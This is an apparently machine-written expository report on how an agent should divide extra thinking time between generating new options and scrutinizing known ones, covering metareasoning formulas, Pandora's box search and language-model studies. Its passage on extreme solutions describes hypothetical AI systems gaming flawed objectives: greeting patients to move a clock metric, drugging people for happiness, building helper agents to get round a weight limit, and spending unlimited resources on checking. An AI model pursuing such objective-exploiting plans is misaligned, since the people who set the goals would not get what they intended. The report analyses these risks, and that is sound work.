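# Whether extra deliberation produces new options or scrutinizes the ones already found

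## Two uses of extra thinking time

An agent, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, almost always stops thinking about a decision before it has considered everything. With extra time, it can look for more options or examine the ones it has already found. Researchers in decision theory and artificial intelligence have asked since the 1960s how much thinking a decision deserves. The narrower question of how to divide that thinking between the two uses bears on one of the older arguments about the dangers of powerful AI systems.

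Suppose a scheduling program tries to shorten waits in a hospital's emergency department by lowering the average time between a patient checking in and a nurse first speaking to them. The program has three draft plans and an hour before the staff rota goes out. Plan A adds a nurse to the evening shift and should save 12 minutes. Plan B opens a separate queue for minor injuries and should save 18. Plan C moves the change of shift away from the evening rush and should save 15. If it had to choose immediately, the program would choose B.

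The program has an hour, though. It could spend the hour searching for more plans, and might find a fourth that saves 25 minutes or ten more that are all worse than B. Or it could spend the hour testing B against last winter's admissions. It might learn that the 18-minute figure came from one unusually quiet fortnight and that 9 minutes is more accurate, in which case it would switch to C. The hour can improve the final choice either by turning up a better plan or by correcting a mistake about the plans the program already has.

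### Terms

A candidate is a plan, action or solution that the agent has found and could choose. Generation is computation that adds new candidates. Scrutiny is computation that tests existing candidates or refines the estimates of their value. A check is one unit of scrutiny. The evaluator is whatever assigns a score to a candidate. In the hospital it is a simulation of the department, and elsewhere it may be a reward model (a program trained to predict which outputs people will approve of), a suite of software tests, or a human judge.

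The objective is the criterion the agent actually pursues, whether someone specified it or the agent learned it. For the scheduling program, that is the average reading on the clock. Intended value is how good a candidate is according to the people who set the objective. Here those people are the hospital's managers, who presumably care about sick people getting treatment sooner.

A high score can therefore mislead in two ways: the estimate can be wrong, as the 18 minutes for plan B was, or the objective itself can be flawed. Suppose the program finds plan D, which moves a nurse from treatment to the entrance to greet every patient who checks in. The program correctly estimates that the average clock reading will fall by 40 minutes, but patients will see a doctor slightly later than before. Plan D is an exploitative candidate, meaning one that scores high because of a flaw in the objective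 and is poor in intended value.

The story of King Midas has the same structure, and *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses it to introduce the problem to students. The king wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold. The genie grants the wish as worded, and the king's food and daughter turn to gold too. The error was in how the king specified his preferences, not in the genie's predictions. AI researchers call the result of optimizing an inaccurate specification "reward hacking."

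### Borderline cases

Much real deliberation looks like a mixture of generation and scrutiny, but one rule classifies most of it. A computation is generation if it adds candidates to the set, and scrutiny if it changes an estimate without adding any.

Repairing a plan is the most common mixed case. Suppose the simulation shows that plan B's separate queue backs up on Monday mornings, and the program adds a second nurse on Mondays. Running the simulation was scrutiny, since it lowered the estimate for B. Adding the nurse then generated a new plan, and the program could still choose the old one. The new plan is untested. What the program knew about B applies only partly to it, and adding the second nurse may cause problems elsewhere in the rota.

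Looking further ahead along a known plan is scrutiny, even when it takes a great deal of computation. A chess program's candidates are the legal moves in the current position. When it follows one of those moves through a dozen replies, it gets a better idea of what the move is worth but adds no new candidate. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) define the agent as starting with a fixed list of actions of unknown value. Each computation yields evidence about those values and none can add to the list, so all thinking in their model is scrutiny. The answer does depend on what the agent is choosing between, so one has to fix what counts as a candidate before applying the rule. If the agent must commit to a whole itinerary and not just a first step, then following the same first step to a different ending produces a new candidate.

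A failed check can also prompt a new idea. Simulating plan B might show that blood tests cause most of the delay, and the program might then generate the option of doing the tests at check-in. The rule counts these as two steps, a check followed by some generation, although the second would not have happened without the first. Checks are therefore somewhat more valuable than their effect on the estimates alone would suggest.

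When a plan is rejected, the next one is often similar. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, described this pattern in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, a reference wiki on AI alignment. If a search finds a plan that meets some criterion and that plan is then blocked, the search may well find a similar plan that meets the same criterion and that the block doesn't cover. For example, if the managers forbid greeting patients at the entrance, the program may propose greeting them in the car park.

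A new candidate is useless until it has a score, so the first scoring is best treated as part of generating it, and later tests as scrutiny. Best-of-n, a common procedure in which a system generates n candidates and chooses the one with the highest score, therefore uses its extra time for generation, even though it calls the evaluator n times.

### The argument from extreme solutions

The distinction starts to matter for safety in Yudkowsky's argument about strong optimizers, set out in LessWrong's *Edge instantiation* (last revised in 2016). Suppose people write down or teach an AI system a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Yudkowsky argues that for most such functions, the outcome with the highest number lies at an extreme edge of the space of solutions. The people who wrote the function would see that outcome as a very strange instance of what they asked for,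 or not an instance at all.

His first example comes from an exchange with Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile and training them to recognize smiles from pictures. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful enough system would fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces, because the smaller each face is, the more of them fit. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to drive unconstrained features to extreme values. This claim is stronger than saying the instruction was ambiguous. A smile picked at random from everything that counts as a smile might be ordinary, but maximizing the number of smiles systematically favors odd ones.

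Modest goals do not obviously avoid this problem. In a second example, someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workplace because its utility function rose with the amount of water. When its owners forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other agents to carry the water. They then try a goal that is either met or unmet, and that four buckets are enough to meet, but the agent keeps refilling the cauldron to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. LessWrong's *Mild optimization* makes the same point with an AI system asked to paint a single car pink, which can always become slightly more certain that one car is pink.

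In Yudkowsky's story about unblocked strategies, the bad candidates come from generating new options. An AI system pursuing human happiness begins by telling jokes and taking out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of administering heroin. When the programmers penalize heroin, it switches to cocaine, and when they penalize the known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. Later it plans to pay humans to administer heroin, and after that to run an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily. Several of these changes happen after the system's options widen, and the plan that worries the programmers is one the system had not previously considered.

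One could therefore reply that real agents search only a little, because searching takes time and money, and people who want a job done can seldom wait for the best conceivable way of doing it. *Don't over-optimize things* gives an everyday example in which Bob is trying to get Alice to a hotel as fast as possible. He gets a helicopter trip down to 57 minutes by having the driver speed to the helipad. He then considers clearing the street outside for a private jet and having Alice parachute onto the hotel roof with an instructor. Someone who stopped after comparing the train with a taxi could not have chosen the parachute plan, because they would never have thought of it. Yudkowsky grants that edge instantiation is much less severe for less advanced agents. In an exchange attached to the Arbital entry, a commenter doubts that anyone will build a system that maximizes an explicit goal minus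 a list of penalties, since the design looks hopeless from the start. Yudkowsky suggests that they may really disagree about whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich space of options. He expects that they will.

One reply is that high stakes justify more search. An extra hour of computation costs about the same whether the decision concerns a lunch order or a national power grid, but a slightly better choice is worth far more for the grid. An agent content with three plans for lunch might reasonably want three hundred for the grid. Yudkowsky also expects, in Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, that cognitively powerful agents will apply strong optimization pressure to themselves. A theorem by Hay and colleagues gives some mathematical support for the link between stakes and thinking. They prove that the number of computations an optimal agent expects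 to perform cannot exceed the value to it of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. This limit rises with the stakes, but it is only an upper bound, and all the computations in their model check options the agent already has. The theorem therefore allows for more thinking at high stakes without implying that any of it would go into finding new plans.

A defender of the first reply can say that a careful agent would spend the extra effort on double-checking. People facing a grave decision often go over their favorite plan again and ask what could go wrong. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, gives an early version of this argument. He criticizes the story of a superintelligent AI system that sets out to make people happy and ends by putting them all on a dopamine drip. He argues that such a system would know that its concepts fit the world loosely,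 that its probabilities could be wrong, and that it had cut its search short, perhaps at a point that affected the result. Knowing this, and with its programmers protesting, it could not coherently treat the drip as a settled conclusion. Loosemore calls the opposite assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility and thinks the doomsday stories depend on it.

Whether double-checking would help depends on what the agent checks. Loosemore quotes an earlier remark in which Yudkowsky said that code comparing a system's motivations with its programmers' intentions was a very good idea. Yudkowsky also warned that a system told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore found this odd, since a system that has to ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone. A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken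 Seriously?* argued instead that an AI system could be thoroughly humble about its beliefs and still not regard its goal as something that could be mistaken. If the nanny's goal is to bring human brain chemistry as close as possible to a recorded sample, doubts about its reasoning give it grounds to re-measure the chemistry but not to reconsider the drip.

Checking may itself become the extreme behavior. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming surer of the count than by stopping, so it could use any amount of resources on checking. This agent checks a result after acting, rather than scrutinizing plans before choosing one, but the example is still a reason not to assume that checking is harmless.

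### Rational metareasoning

Rational metareasoning can specify how an agent should divide its time. It treats each piece of thinking as an action that uses time or other resources and has an expected benefit. Hay and colleagues trace it to information value theory, which Ronald Howard published in 1966 and James Matheson applied to computation in 1968. Also in 1968, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control search in chess. He later used the term "Type II rationality" for an agent that optimally decides what to think about before it acts. Eric Horvitz brought the approach into AI in the 1980s. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman used the expected value of computation to control how much effort a program spent before acting in a high-stakes medical domain. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, whose papers include *Principles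 of metareasoning* (1991), modeled the results of computations explicitly and tested the method on the board game Othello. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues describe a Mars rover that plans while a sandstorm approaches. Each extra minute of planning improves the plan, but it also drains the battery and gives the storm time to get closer. The rover decides only whether to keep thinking or act, not which kind of thinking to do.

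That further decision is the one that matters for the scheduling program at four o'clock. When the stakes are high, does a rational agent use its extra time to generate new options or to scrutinize the ones it has? If it scrutinizes, is it less likely to end up with something like plan D, given that simulating plan D would only confirm the 40 minutes?

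## The value of one more computation

To compare an hour of looking for plans with an hour of testing them, the scheduling program needs to price both in the same unit. Rational metareasoning does this with the value of computation. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

VOC(c, b) = E[ max E(U(a′) | b′) ] − max E(U(a) | b) − cost(c)

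Here c is the computation being considered, such as a simulation of plan B, and b is the agent's current beliefs. U(a) is the value of taking action a, so E(U(a) | b) is the agent's current estimate of that value, and the maximum over all actions is the estimate for its current favorite. The computation will leave the agent with new beliefs b′. The agent can't know b′ in advance, but it can give each possibility a probability, and the outer E averages over them. Under each b′, the agent would choose the action a′ that then looks best, which may differ from its current favorite. The last term is the cost of the computation, in the same units as U. A rational agent performs the computation with the highest value, and acts when no computation has a positive value.

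In the hospital, plan B should save 18 minutes and plan C 15. Suppose a test of B will reveal that it really saves either 27 minutes or 9, with equal probability. If the result is 27, the program keeps B. If it is 9, the program switches to C and saves 15. The average saving is then 21 minutes, up from 18, so the test is worth 3 minutes minus the value of the hour it takes. Now suppose the test could only reveal 20 minutes or 16. Either result would change the estimate for B, but the program would still choose B, so the average saving would stay at 18 minutes and the test would be worth nothing.

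A computation has value only if its result might change the choice. In *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, Sezener and Dayan (2020) discuss a common variant of the formula that makes this explicit. It uses the updated beliefs to compare the best action after the computation with the previously preferred action, and it is positive exactly when there is some chance that the choice will change. For a simple choice among options, the variant and the original formula agree, because a rational agent can't expect its estimate of the previously preferred action to rise or fall.

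U is the agent's own objective. The hospital's managers would care a great deal about the result of a test of whether patients really see a doctor sooner under plan D, but the test's value of computation for the program is zero, because no result would change the predicted clock reading.

### Favorites, rivals and new candidates

Checking an option is valuable only if the result could change which option ranks first, either by dropping the favorite below the runner-up or by raising a rival above the favorite. Hay and colleagues derive upper limits on the value of each kind of check. These limits shrink exponentially with the product of the number of samples already taken of the option and the square of its distance from the option it would have to cross. An agent therefore gains little from checking an option that is far behind or already heavily tested.

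Their model doesn't include generating new options, but the same reasoning applies. Generating an option is valuable only if the new option could turn out better than the current favorite. A bad option does no harm beyond the time it takes, because the agent can ignore it.

Suppose the favorite has an estimated value of 10 and its rival 9, with independent, normally distributed uncertainties that each have a standard deviation of 2. A perfect check on the favorite reveals its true value, and the agent switches if that value is below 9. This happens about 31% of the time, and switching then gains the agent 1.28 on average, so the check is worth about 0.40. A perfect check on the rival is worth the same, because the rival has to rise by 1 to change the choice, just as the favorite has to fall by 1.

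In general, if an option's estimated value has to move by d to change the choice, and the standard deviation of the movement is s, the value of the computation is s × [φ(d/s) − (d/s) × (1 − Φ(d/s))]. Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point.

Now let the agent generate a new candidate and evaluate it fully. Its generator is mediocre, and produces candidates with an average value of 6. A newcomer therefore has to land 4 above the generator's average to matter at all. How much the attempt is worth depends on how widely the generator's output varies:

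| Computation | Distance to cover | Standard deviation | Chance of changing the choice | Value before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check on the favorite | 1 | 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| Perfect check on the rival | 1 | 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| New candidate, consistent generator | 4 | 3 | 9% | 0.13 |
| New candidate, erratic generator | 4 | 6 | 25% | 0.91 |

With a standard deviation of 3, a check is worth about three times as much as a new candidate. With a standard deviation of 6, a new candidate is worth more than twice as much as a check, even though the average quality of the generator's output is the same. The ranking reverses at a standard deviation of about 4.25.

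Checking can become the better choice again once we account for the resources each computation uses. If we deduct 0.60 for producing and evaluating the erratic generator's candidate and 0.05 for a check, the check has a slightly higher net value, 0.35 against 0.31.

The value of a new candidate also depends on the agent evaluating it fully. Without a score, the agent's best estimate of the new candidate is 6, so the agent will stay with the favorite. If the agent can get only a rough first score, whose error has a standard deviation of 6, the value of a new candidate from the erratic generator drops from 0.91 to 0.39, about the same as the value of a perfect check on the favorite.

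### Pricing a single successor in a game tree

To judge whether generating another option is worthwhile, an agent has to estimate how good the options it hasn't seen might be. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), Russell worked out how a game-playing program could do this. His earlier programs with Eric Wefald chose which position to explore next, then generated all of its successors (the positions reachable from it in one move) together. The new program, MGSS2, generates one successor at a time and estimates whether another is worth the computation.

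This is still scrutiny, like the chess program's lookahead in the previous section. But the program has seen only some of the options at a position and must work out what the unseen ones are likely to add, and generating new options requires the same calculation.

When it is the opponent's turn, the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so the position is worth at most the lowest value among the replies examined so far. Russell treats the unseen replies as independent draws from a probability distribution. If a single draw has probability Q(x) of falling below x, the lowest of m draws falls below x with probability 1 − (1 − Q(x))^m. From this the program computes the value of a partly explored position and how that value might change if it examined a few more replies. It then carries the possible changes up the tree to the move they affect. For a move other than the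 current best, the expected benefit of examining more replies is the average amount by which the move's new value exceeds that of the current best, counting zero when it doesn't. The same calculation gives the value of checking the rival in the example above.

Most successors have no chance of changing the choice, and the program can discard them without the full calculation. Russell gives four tests for positions that lie below a move other than the current best:

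- The position's parent must itself be relevant, unless the parent is the root of the tree.
- If the program is to move, the position must be the worst for it among the known successors of its parent. Otherwise the opponent would prefer a different branch, and an improvement here would change nothing.
- If the opponent is to move, the position must be able to rise above the level at which it starts to affect the top-level move. Below that level, the program has better alternatives higher up the path.
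- Even an unlimited rise in the position's value must be able to lift the top-level move above the current best.

Russell tested MGSS2 at Othello against alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, which looks ahead to a fixed depth and skips branches that cannot affect the result. Both programs used the same function to evaluate positions. Against alpha-beta at depth 2, each program won 8 games, and MGSS2 examined 9,280 positions to alpha-beta's 44,866. Against depth 6, MGSS2 won 6 games to 2 and examined 76,371 positions to alpha-beta's 4,640,323, about one for every 60.

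The results cover only 24 games, and Russell called them preliminary. If two players were equally strong, a given one would score 6–2 or better about one time in seven. Russell had also adjusted the time penalty in MGSS2 to make it play at least as well as its opponent, so the reduction in positions examined measures the method better than the wins do. A 60-to-1 reduction is hard to attribute to luck, but it leaves out the time MGSS2 spends deciding what to examine.

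The estimates also depended on knowing how much successors vary. For Othello, Russell could get this from game statistics. An agent looking for a new kind of plan may have no such statistics, and the table shows that how much its generated options vary can determine whether generating more options or scrutinizing the ones it has is the better use of its time.

### Looking only one step ahead

The formula so far gives the value of a single computation, but an agent usually performs many. The optimal policy accounts for everything the agent might compute afterwards. Finding this policy is generally impractical, and Sezener and Dayan cite a proof by Lin and colleagues that, for a broad class of problems, metareasoning is harder than the reasoning it is supposed to control.

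Hay and colleagues' limit on the optimal policy's expected number of computations is the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, learning the true values of both the favorite and the rival would be worth about 0.70, which is less than twice 0.40 because the benefits of the two checks overlap. If each check costs 0.02, an optimal agent that can check only these two options expects to make at most 35 checks.

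The limit applies only to the average number of computations. Hay and colleagues describe an agent choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. If each simulation lowers the agent's utility by a small enough amount, the optimal agent keeps simulating the uncertain option as long as the numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one. Most runs end quickly, but no fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough.

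Programs have often valued each computation as if it were the last one before acting. Russell and Wefald (1989) made this single-step assumption in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. They showed that it is untenable in general, but an Othello program built on it still soundly beat alpha-beta search while examining far fewer positions.

Hay and colleagues prove that the resulting one-step rule never continues computing when the optimal policy would stop. It can stop too early, but if it would also stop in every situation that further computation could lead to, stopping now is optimal.

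The one-step rule stops early because changing one's mind often takes more than one result. Suppose the agent has only noisy checks on the favorite, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 6 and average out over repeated checks. One check is worth about 0.015, because a single noisy result will rarely pull the estimate from 10 to below 9. Four checks together are worth about 0.11. If each check reduces the payoff by 0.02, an agent following the one-step rule makes none, although four would add about 0.11 to the payoff and subtract only 0.08.

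Economists have known about this pattern since Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described it in 1984. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) gives the standard explanation. When an agent has a limited number of options, each is the best choice over a range of beliefs. A little information usually moves the agent's beliefs only within that range, so the choice stays the same. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, conclude that someone with many similar options and a fixed budget for testing them often does better to ignore some completely than to test each one a little.

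Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) note in *Learning to select computations* that the one-step rule is optimal when each additional computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Their counterexample is an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not make her confident enough to leave a city alone, but two or more could. To measure how far the rule falls short, they let an agent gather up to 29 noisy pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question, with a penalty for each. A policy they had trained to look further ahead did 20% better than the one-step rule on average.

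They also tried a problem in which the agent divides its simulations among two to five options. The one-step rule scored 0.60, the trained policy 0.65 and the optimal policy 0.66. A policy that always ran as many simulations as it could scored only 0.20, because each simulation reduced its score. So in this setting, stopping too early lowered the score modestly, and much less than never stopping early did. With 25 options, Hay and colleagues found that the one-step rule's performance levels off, because it soon reaches a point where no single computation can change the choice.

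The same bias can affect new ideas. Suppose the agent uses the erratic generator, and each score it gives a new candidate has an error with a standard deviation of 12. A new candidate is worth about 0.08 with one score but about 0.39 with four. An agent that looks only as far as the first score will often decide against generating a candidate. If it counts generation and scoring as separate computations and looks only one ahead, it will never use this generator, since an unscored candidate is worth exactly zero to it.

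The one-step rule also ignores the value of a fallback. Suppose the agent generates a candidate and learns that it is worth exactly 9.8. The one-step rule assigns it no value because the favorite is expected to be worth 10. But the agent now has a better alternative if the favorite turns out to be worth less than 9.8, so the value of a perfect check on the favorite rises from 0.40 to 0.70. A new candidate can also make that check less valuable. If the candidate were worth exactly 14, it would become the favorite, and checking the old one would be worth only 0.02. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) shows more generally that adding an option to a decision makes information more valuable exactly when it makes the decision-maker more reactive to information. Because of these interactions, rules that score each option separately can also fail.

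Sezener and Dayan use two rooms to illustrate how the value of having more options depends on being able to inspect them. One room contains two boxes of money and the other contains five. You must choose a room and then pick one box. The rooms are equally good if you have to pick blind, so the extra boxes are worth something only if you can look inside before picking. For example, if each box holds a random amount between £0 and £100, a blind pick yields £50 on average in either room, while looking first yields about £67 in the room with two boxes and £83 in the room with five.

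The one-step rule can therefore undervalue both a series of checks and a new idea that needs several checks. In the examples here, going from one check to four multiplied the value of checking the favorite by seven and the value of a new candidate by five, but different noise levels would reverse that order. The rule is most clearly biased against generating new candidates when the agent values generation separately from the evaluation that must follow it.

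Several methods look further ahead without solving the whole problem. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of computations but assumes that all of them will concern the same option. It handles a series of checks on the favorite well, and it clearly outperformed the one-step rule in their test with 25 options. The true benefit of a computation lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information, so Callaway and colleagues learn from experience how to weight the two. In their yes-or-no problem, the best fit put all the weight on the one-step value when the penalty for each computation was large, and most of it on perfect information when the penalty was small. This makes sense because an agent that can run many computations should care less about the effect of the next one alone.

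### Uses in language models

De Sabbata and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) use the value of computation to train language models. They score a chain of reasoning by how much it raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model writes four chains for each training question, and the researchers train it on those that score above the average for that question.

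They compared this with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on the chains that lead to correct answers, whatever their length. With the new method, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters used 171 tokens per answer, compared with 223 under STaR, and its accuracy was 50.1% rather than 47.4%. It also used about half as many tokens on easy questions as on hard ones. An 8-billion-parameter model also used fewer tokens than under STaR, but it adapted to difficulty no better. On an unfamiliar set of questions, its accuracy was lower, at 36.4% against 40.2%, although the margins of error overlap.

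This method evaluates a whole chain after it is finished, using the correct answer. An agent in the middle of a problem has to predict what more thinking would do. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (Chu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard that is by repeatedly stopping two models as they worked on mathematics problems and comparing the answer each would give immediately with its answer after another 256 tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the extra reasoning corrected 26.6% of wrong answers and made 1.4% of right ones wrong. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the figures were 18.9% and 1.9%. At Qwen3-8B's rates, more reasoning improves accuracy whenever more than about 5% of current answers are wrong.

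Roughly three quarters of Qwen3's wrong answers stayed wrong, however, so the extra tokens used on them were wasted. Chu and colleagues built simple controllers to predict where more reasoning would help, but these mostly learned to recognize wrong answers and gave little further information about which ones the model could repair. An answer that is probably wrong, like an option with an uncertain value, is worth more thought only if the thought is likely to lead to a better choice. The controllers also looked only one block ahead, so they shared the limitation of the one-step rule.

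None of this work prices generation separately from scrutiny, since a chain of reasoning can contain both. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, come closer. Their learner predicts a series of yes-or-no labels using simple rules, and when some predictions fail it can pay to consider a richer family of rules. That is a form of generation, because it adds rules that the learner wasn't considering before. Roughly, paying is worthwhile when

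H × [pΔ − (1 − p)δ] > cost

where H is the number of predictions still to make and p is the probability that the learner needs the richer family. Δ is the loss per prediction from doing without the richer family when it is needed, and δ is the loss from using it when it isn't.

Except at the lowest prices, the richer family became the more probable explanation long before it was worth paying for, so evidence that the learner's options were missing something was not enough to justify looking for it. Small models that Li and colleagues trained learned when to pay, but existing language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not. When shown only the history of labels, they made the same decision whatever it contained, even though their predictions had begun to shift towards the richer rules. When the researchers told them how much they would gain by expanding, they weighed that gain against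 the price and the remaining predictions only if they could reason at length first.

Systems built around larger models now choose explicitly between generation and scrutiny. *CoBa* (2026) treats sampling a new solution, running one of several verifiers and stopping as separate actions, and accounts for the resources each one uses. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta built a controller that directs other model calls. If a proof depends on one uncertain lemma, for example, the controller compares having the lemma checked with starting a fresh attempt, given the remaining budget. It assesses the value of each option in words, without computing the formula.

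The controller helped when the budget was large. On a benchmark where agents reconstruct software, GPT-5.5 scored 71.5% with it and 63.7% with a simpler controller that chose each action in a single call. But deliberating about what to compute also uses computation. With a budget of 400 model calls on the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the elaborate controller and 62.7% with the simpler one. The elaborate controller did better when the budget was raised to 1,200 calls, scoring 67.2% against 65.3%.

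## When to look for new options and when to inspect known ones

Since the 1970s, economists have studied a simpler version of the scheduling program's problem, in which a single inspection reveals everything about an option. Without noisy checks, they can calculate the best order of work exactly.

### A fixed set of boxes

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines a searcher called Pandora who faces several closed boxes. Each box holds a reward of unknown size, but Pandora knows how likely each size is. She can pay a fee to open a box, and she can stop at any time and keep only the best reward she has found.

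Weitzman gives each box a number, its reservation value (his own term is "reservation price"). Suppose Pandora already holds a sure reward of z and only one closed box remains. If z is small she should open the box, and if z is large she should keep what she has. The reservation value is the z at which the two are equally good. If delay costs nothing, it solves

c = E[max(0, X − z)]

where c is the fee and X is the reward in the box. At a fallback of this size, opening the box would have a value of computation of exactly zero.

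Pandora should keep opening the closed box with the highest reservation value, and stop once the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. Weitzman proved that no other strategy does better on average. A box's reservation value depends only on that box, so Pandora can calculate it without considering the other boxes or planning her later moves.

If a box costs c to open and pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing, its reservation value is R − c/p. Pandora would have to open 1/p such boxes on average to win once, so the reservation value is the prize minus the average cost of winning it.

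The resulting order can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two cheaper production processes but would use only the better one. Process alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Process omega costs 20 and takes two periods. It has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The interest rate is 10% per period.

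Alpha is cheaper, faster and less risky, and it saves more on average. Developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 to the company, compared with 19.7 for omega alone, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would start with alpha. But when the formula includes delay, the reservation values are about 56 for alpha and 58 for omega. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

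The company should start with omega because a success would let it stop and save the cost of alpha. If omega fails, alpha is still available. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) offers the intuition that opening the apparently worse box first gives the searcher more information about what to do next. Only the upper end of the distribution affects the order. Making bad outcomes worse leaves the reservation value unchanged, while spreading out the good ones raises it. The previous section's erratic generator was valuable for the same reason.

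Choosing the right order brings a small gain here, 0.4 out of 56, and only if the company is free to develop both processes. If it could develop just one, it should choose alpha. More generally, Weitzman's rule can fail when Pandora is allowed to open only some of the boxes.

### Adding discovery

In Weitzman's model, Pandora knows about every box from the start. Weitzman lists "randomly generated new opportunities" among the things the model leaves out, and *Optimal Search and Discovery* (Greminger, 2021) adds them. Greminger's example is a consumer who wants a mobile phone but has heard of only one or two. The consumer can buy a phone they have already read a full review of, read the review of another phone they know about, or look for phones they haven't heard of.

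In this report's terms, the agent can choose a candidate, inspect one, or generate more. When it discovers a candidate, it sees a first score, x. Inspection costs c_s and reveals a further amount, y, which may be negative, and the candidate is then worth x + y. Discovery costs c_d. Each action has its own reservation value:

- Choosing an inspected candidate: z_b = x + y.
- Inspecting a candidate with first score x: the z_s that solves E[max(0, x + Y − z_s)] = c_s.
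- Discovering one more candidate: the z_d that solves E[max(0, Q(X, z_d))] = c_d, where Q(x, z) = E[max(0, x + Y − z)] − c_s.

Capital letters stand for amounts the agent doesn't yet know. The inspection value is Weitzman's reservation value. In the formula for discovery, Q is the net gain from inspecting the new option when the agent has a fallback worth z. The agent inspects the new option only if Q is positive, so the formula treats a negative Q as zero.

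Greminger proves that the agent should always take the action with the highest of these values. If that action is to choose an option, the search ends.

The discovery value leaves out every candidate the agent might discover after the next one. It still avoids the problem that made the one-step rule reject new ideas, because it includes the inspection that may follow a discovery. The omission does no harm as long as the prospects of discovery never improve during the search. The rule therefore still works if later candidates tend to be worse, although the discovery value then falls over time. It also works with several sources of candidates, each with its own discovery value.

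### A worked example

Suppose an agent can draw any number of new sketches for a design. Each new sketch is worth 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the agent sees its value immediately. Inspecting a sketch then adds or subtracts 6 with equal probability, so a good sketch ends up at 10 or −2 and a poor one at 6 or −6. Each discovery or inspection subtracts 0.5 from the agent's payoff, and the agent can always give up and receive 0.

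Inspecting a good sketch has a reservation value of 9, because a half chance of improving on 9 by 1 is worth 0.5, which equals the cost of inspection. By the same calculation, inspecting a poor sketch has a reservation value of 5. Discovery has a reservation value of 7. With a fallback of 7, inspecting a good sketch would gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 1 on average, and inspecting a poor one wouldn't be worthwhile. Half of new sketches are good, so discovering a sketch gains 0.5 on average, which equals the cost of discovery.

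The agent begins with nothing, so it draws a sketch. Suppose the sketch is poor. Its inspection value is 5, which is less than 7, so the agent puts it aside and draws another. This one is good. Its inspection value is 9, which is more than 7, so the agent inspects it and finds that it is worth −2. Discovery is again the best remaining action, so the agent draws a third sketch, which is also good. The agent inspects it, finds that it is worth 10, and chooses it. Subtracting 2.5 for the three discoveries and two inspections leaves the agent with 7.5.

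On average, the agent needs four discoveries and two inspections to find a 10. Together these reduce the payoff by 3, leaving 7, which is the discovery value. The agent never returns to the poor sketch while it can still draw new ones. If there were no more new sketches after the second, it would go back and inspect the poor one, since 5 is better than nothing.

Dividing both costs by ten has the same effect on the agent's decisions as multiplying every value by ten and leaving the costs alone, which is a tenfold increase in scale stakes.

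| Action | Reservation value at a cost of 0.5 | Reservation value at a cost of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a good sketch | 9 | 9.9 |
| Inspect a poor sketch | 5 | 5.9 |
| Discover a new sketch | 7 | 9.7 |

An agent that already has a plan worth 8 and no good sketch waiting stops at the original costs, because 8 is more than 7. At the lower costs it looks for new options, because 9.7 is more than 8. It leaves any poor sketches it has put aside uninspected.

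The reduction in effort per computation raises the value of discovery three times as much as that of inspection, because discovery takes three times as many computations to succeed. The reservation value of a good sketch is 10 minus the effort of two inspections, the average number needed for one success. The discovery value is 10 minus the effort of six computations.

Four of those six computations are discoveries, so in this example, making each discovery easier saves twice as much effort as making each inspection easier by the same amount. Greminger proves more generally that, for agents that discover one option at a time, making discovery easier raises the expected payoff more than making inspection easier does, once there are enough options to discover.

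Whether the agent moves from stopping to discovery depends on how common good sketches are and on what the agent already has. If only one new sketch in twenty were good, the discovery value would be 4.2 at the original costs and 7.9 at the lower ones, and an agent holding a plan worth 8 would stop in both cases. With the original sketches, an agent that holds a plan worth 9.5 and has a good sketch waiting stops at the original costs. At the lower costs it inspects the sketch, because inspection has a value of 9.9, compared with 9.7 for discovery and 9.5 for the plan. In this case, higher stakes lead first to more scrutiny.

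### Learning gradually

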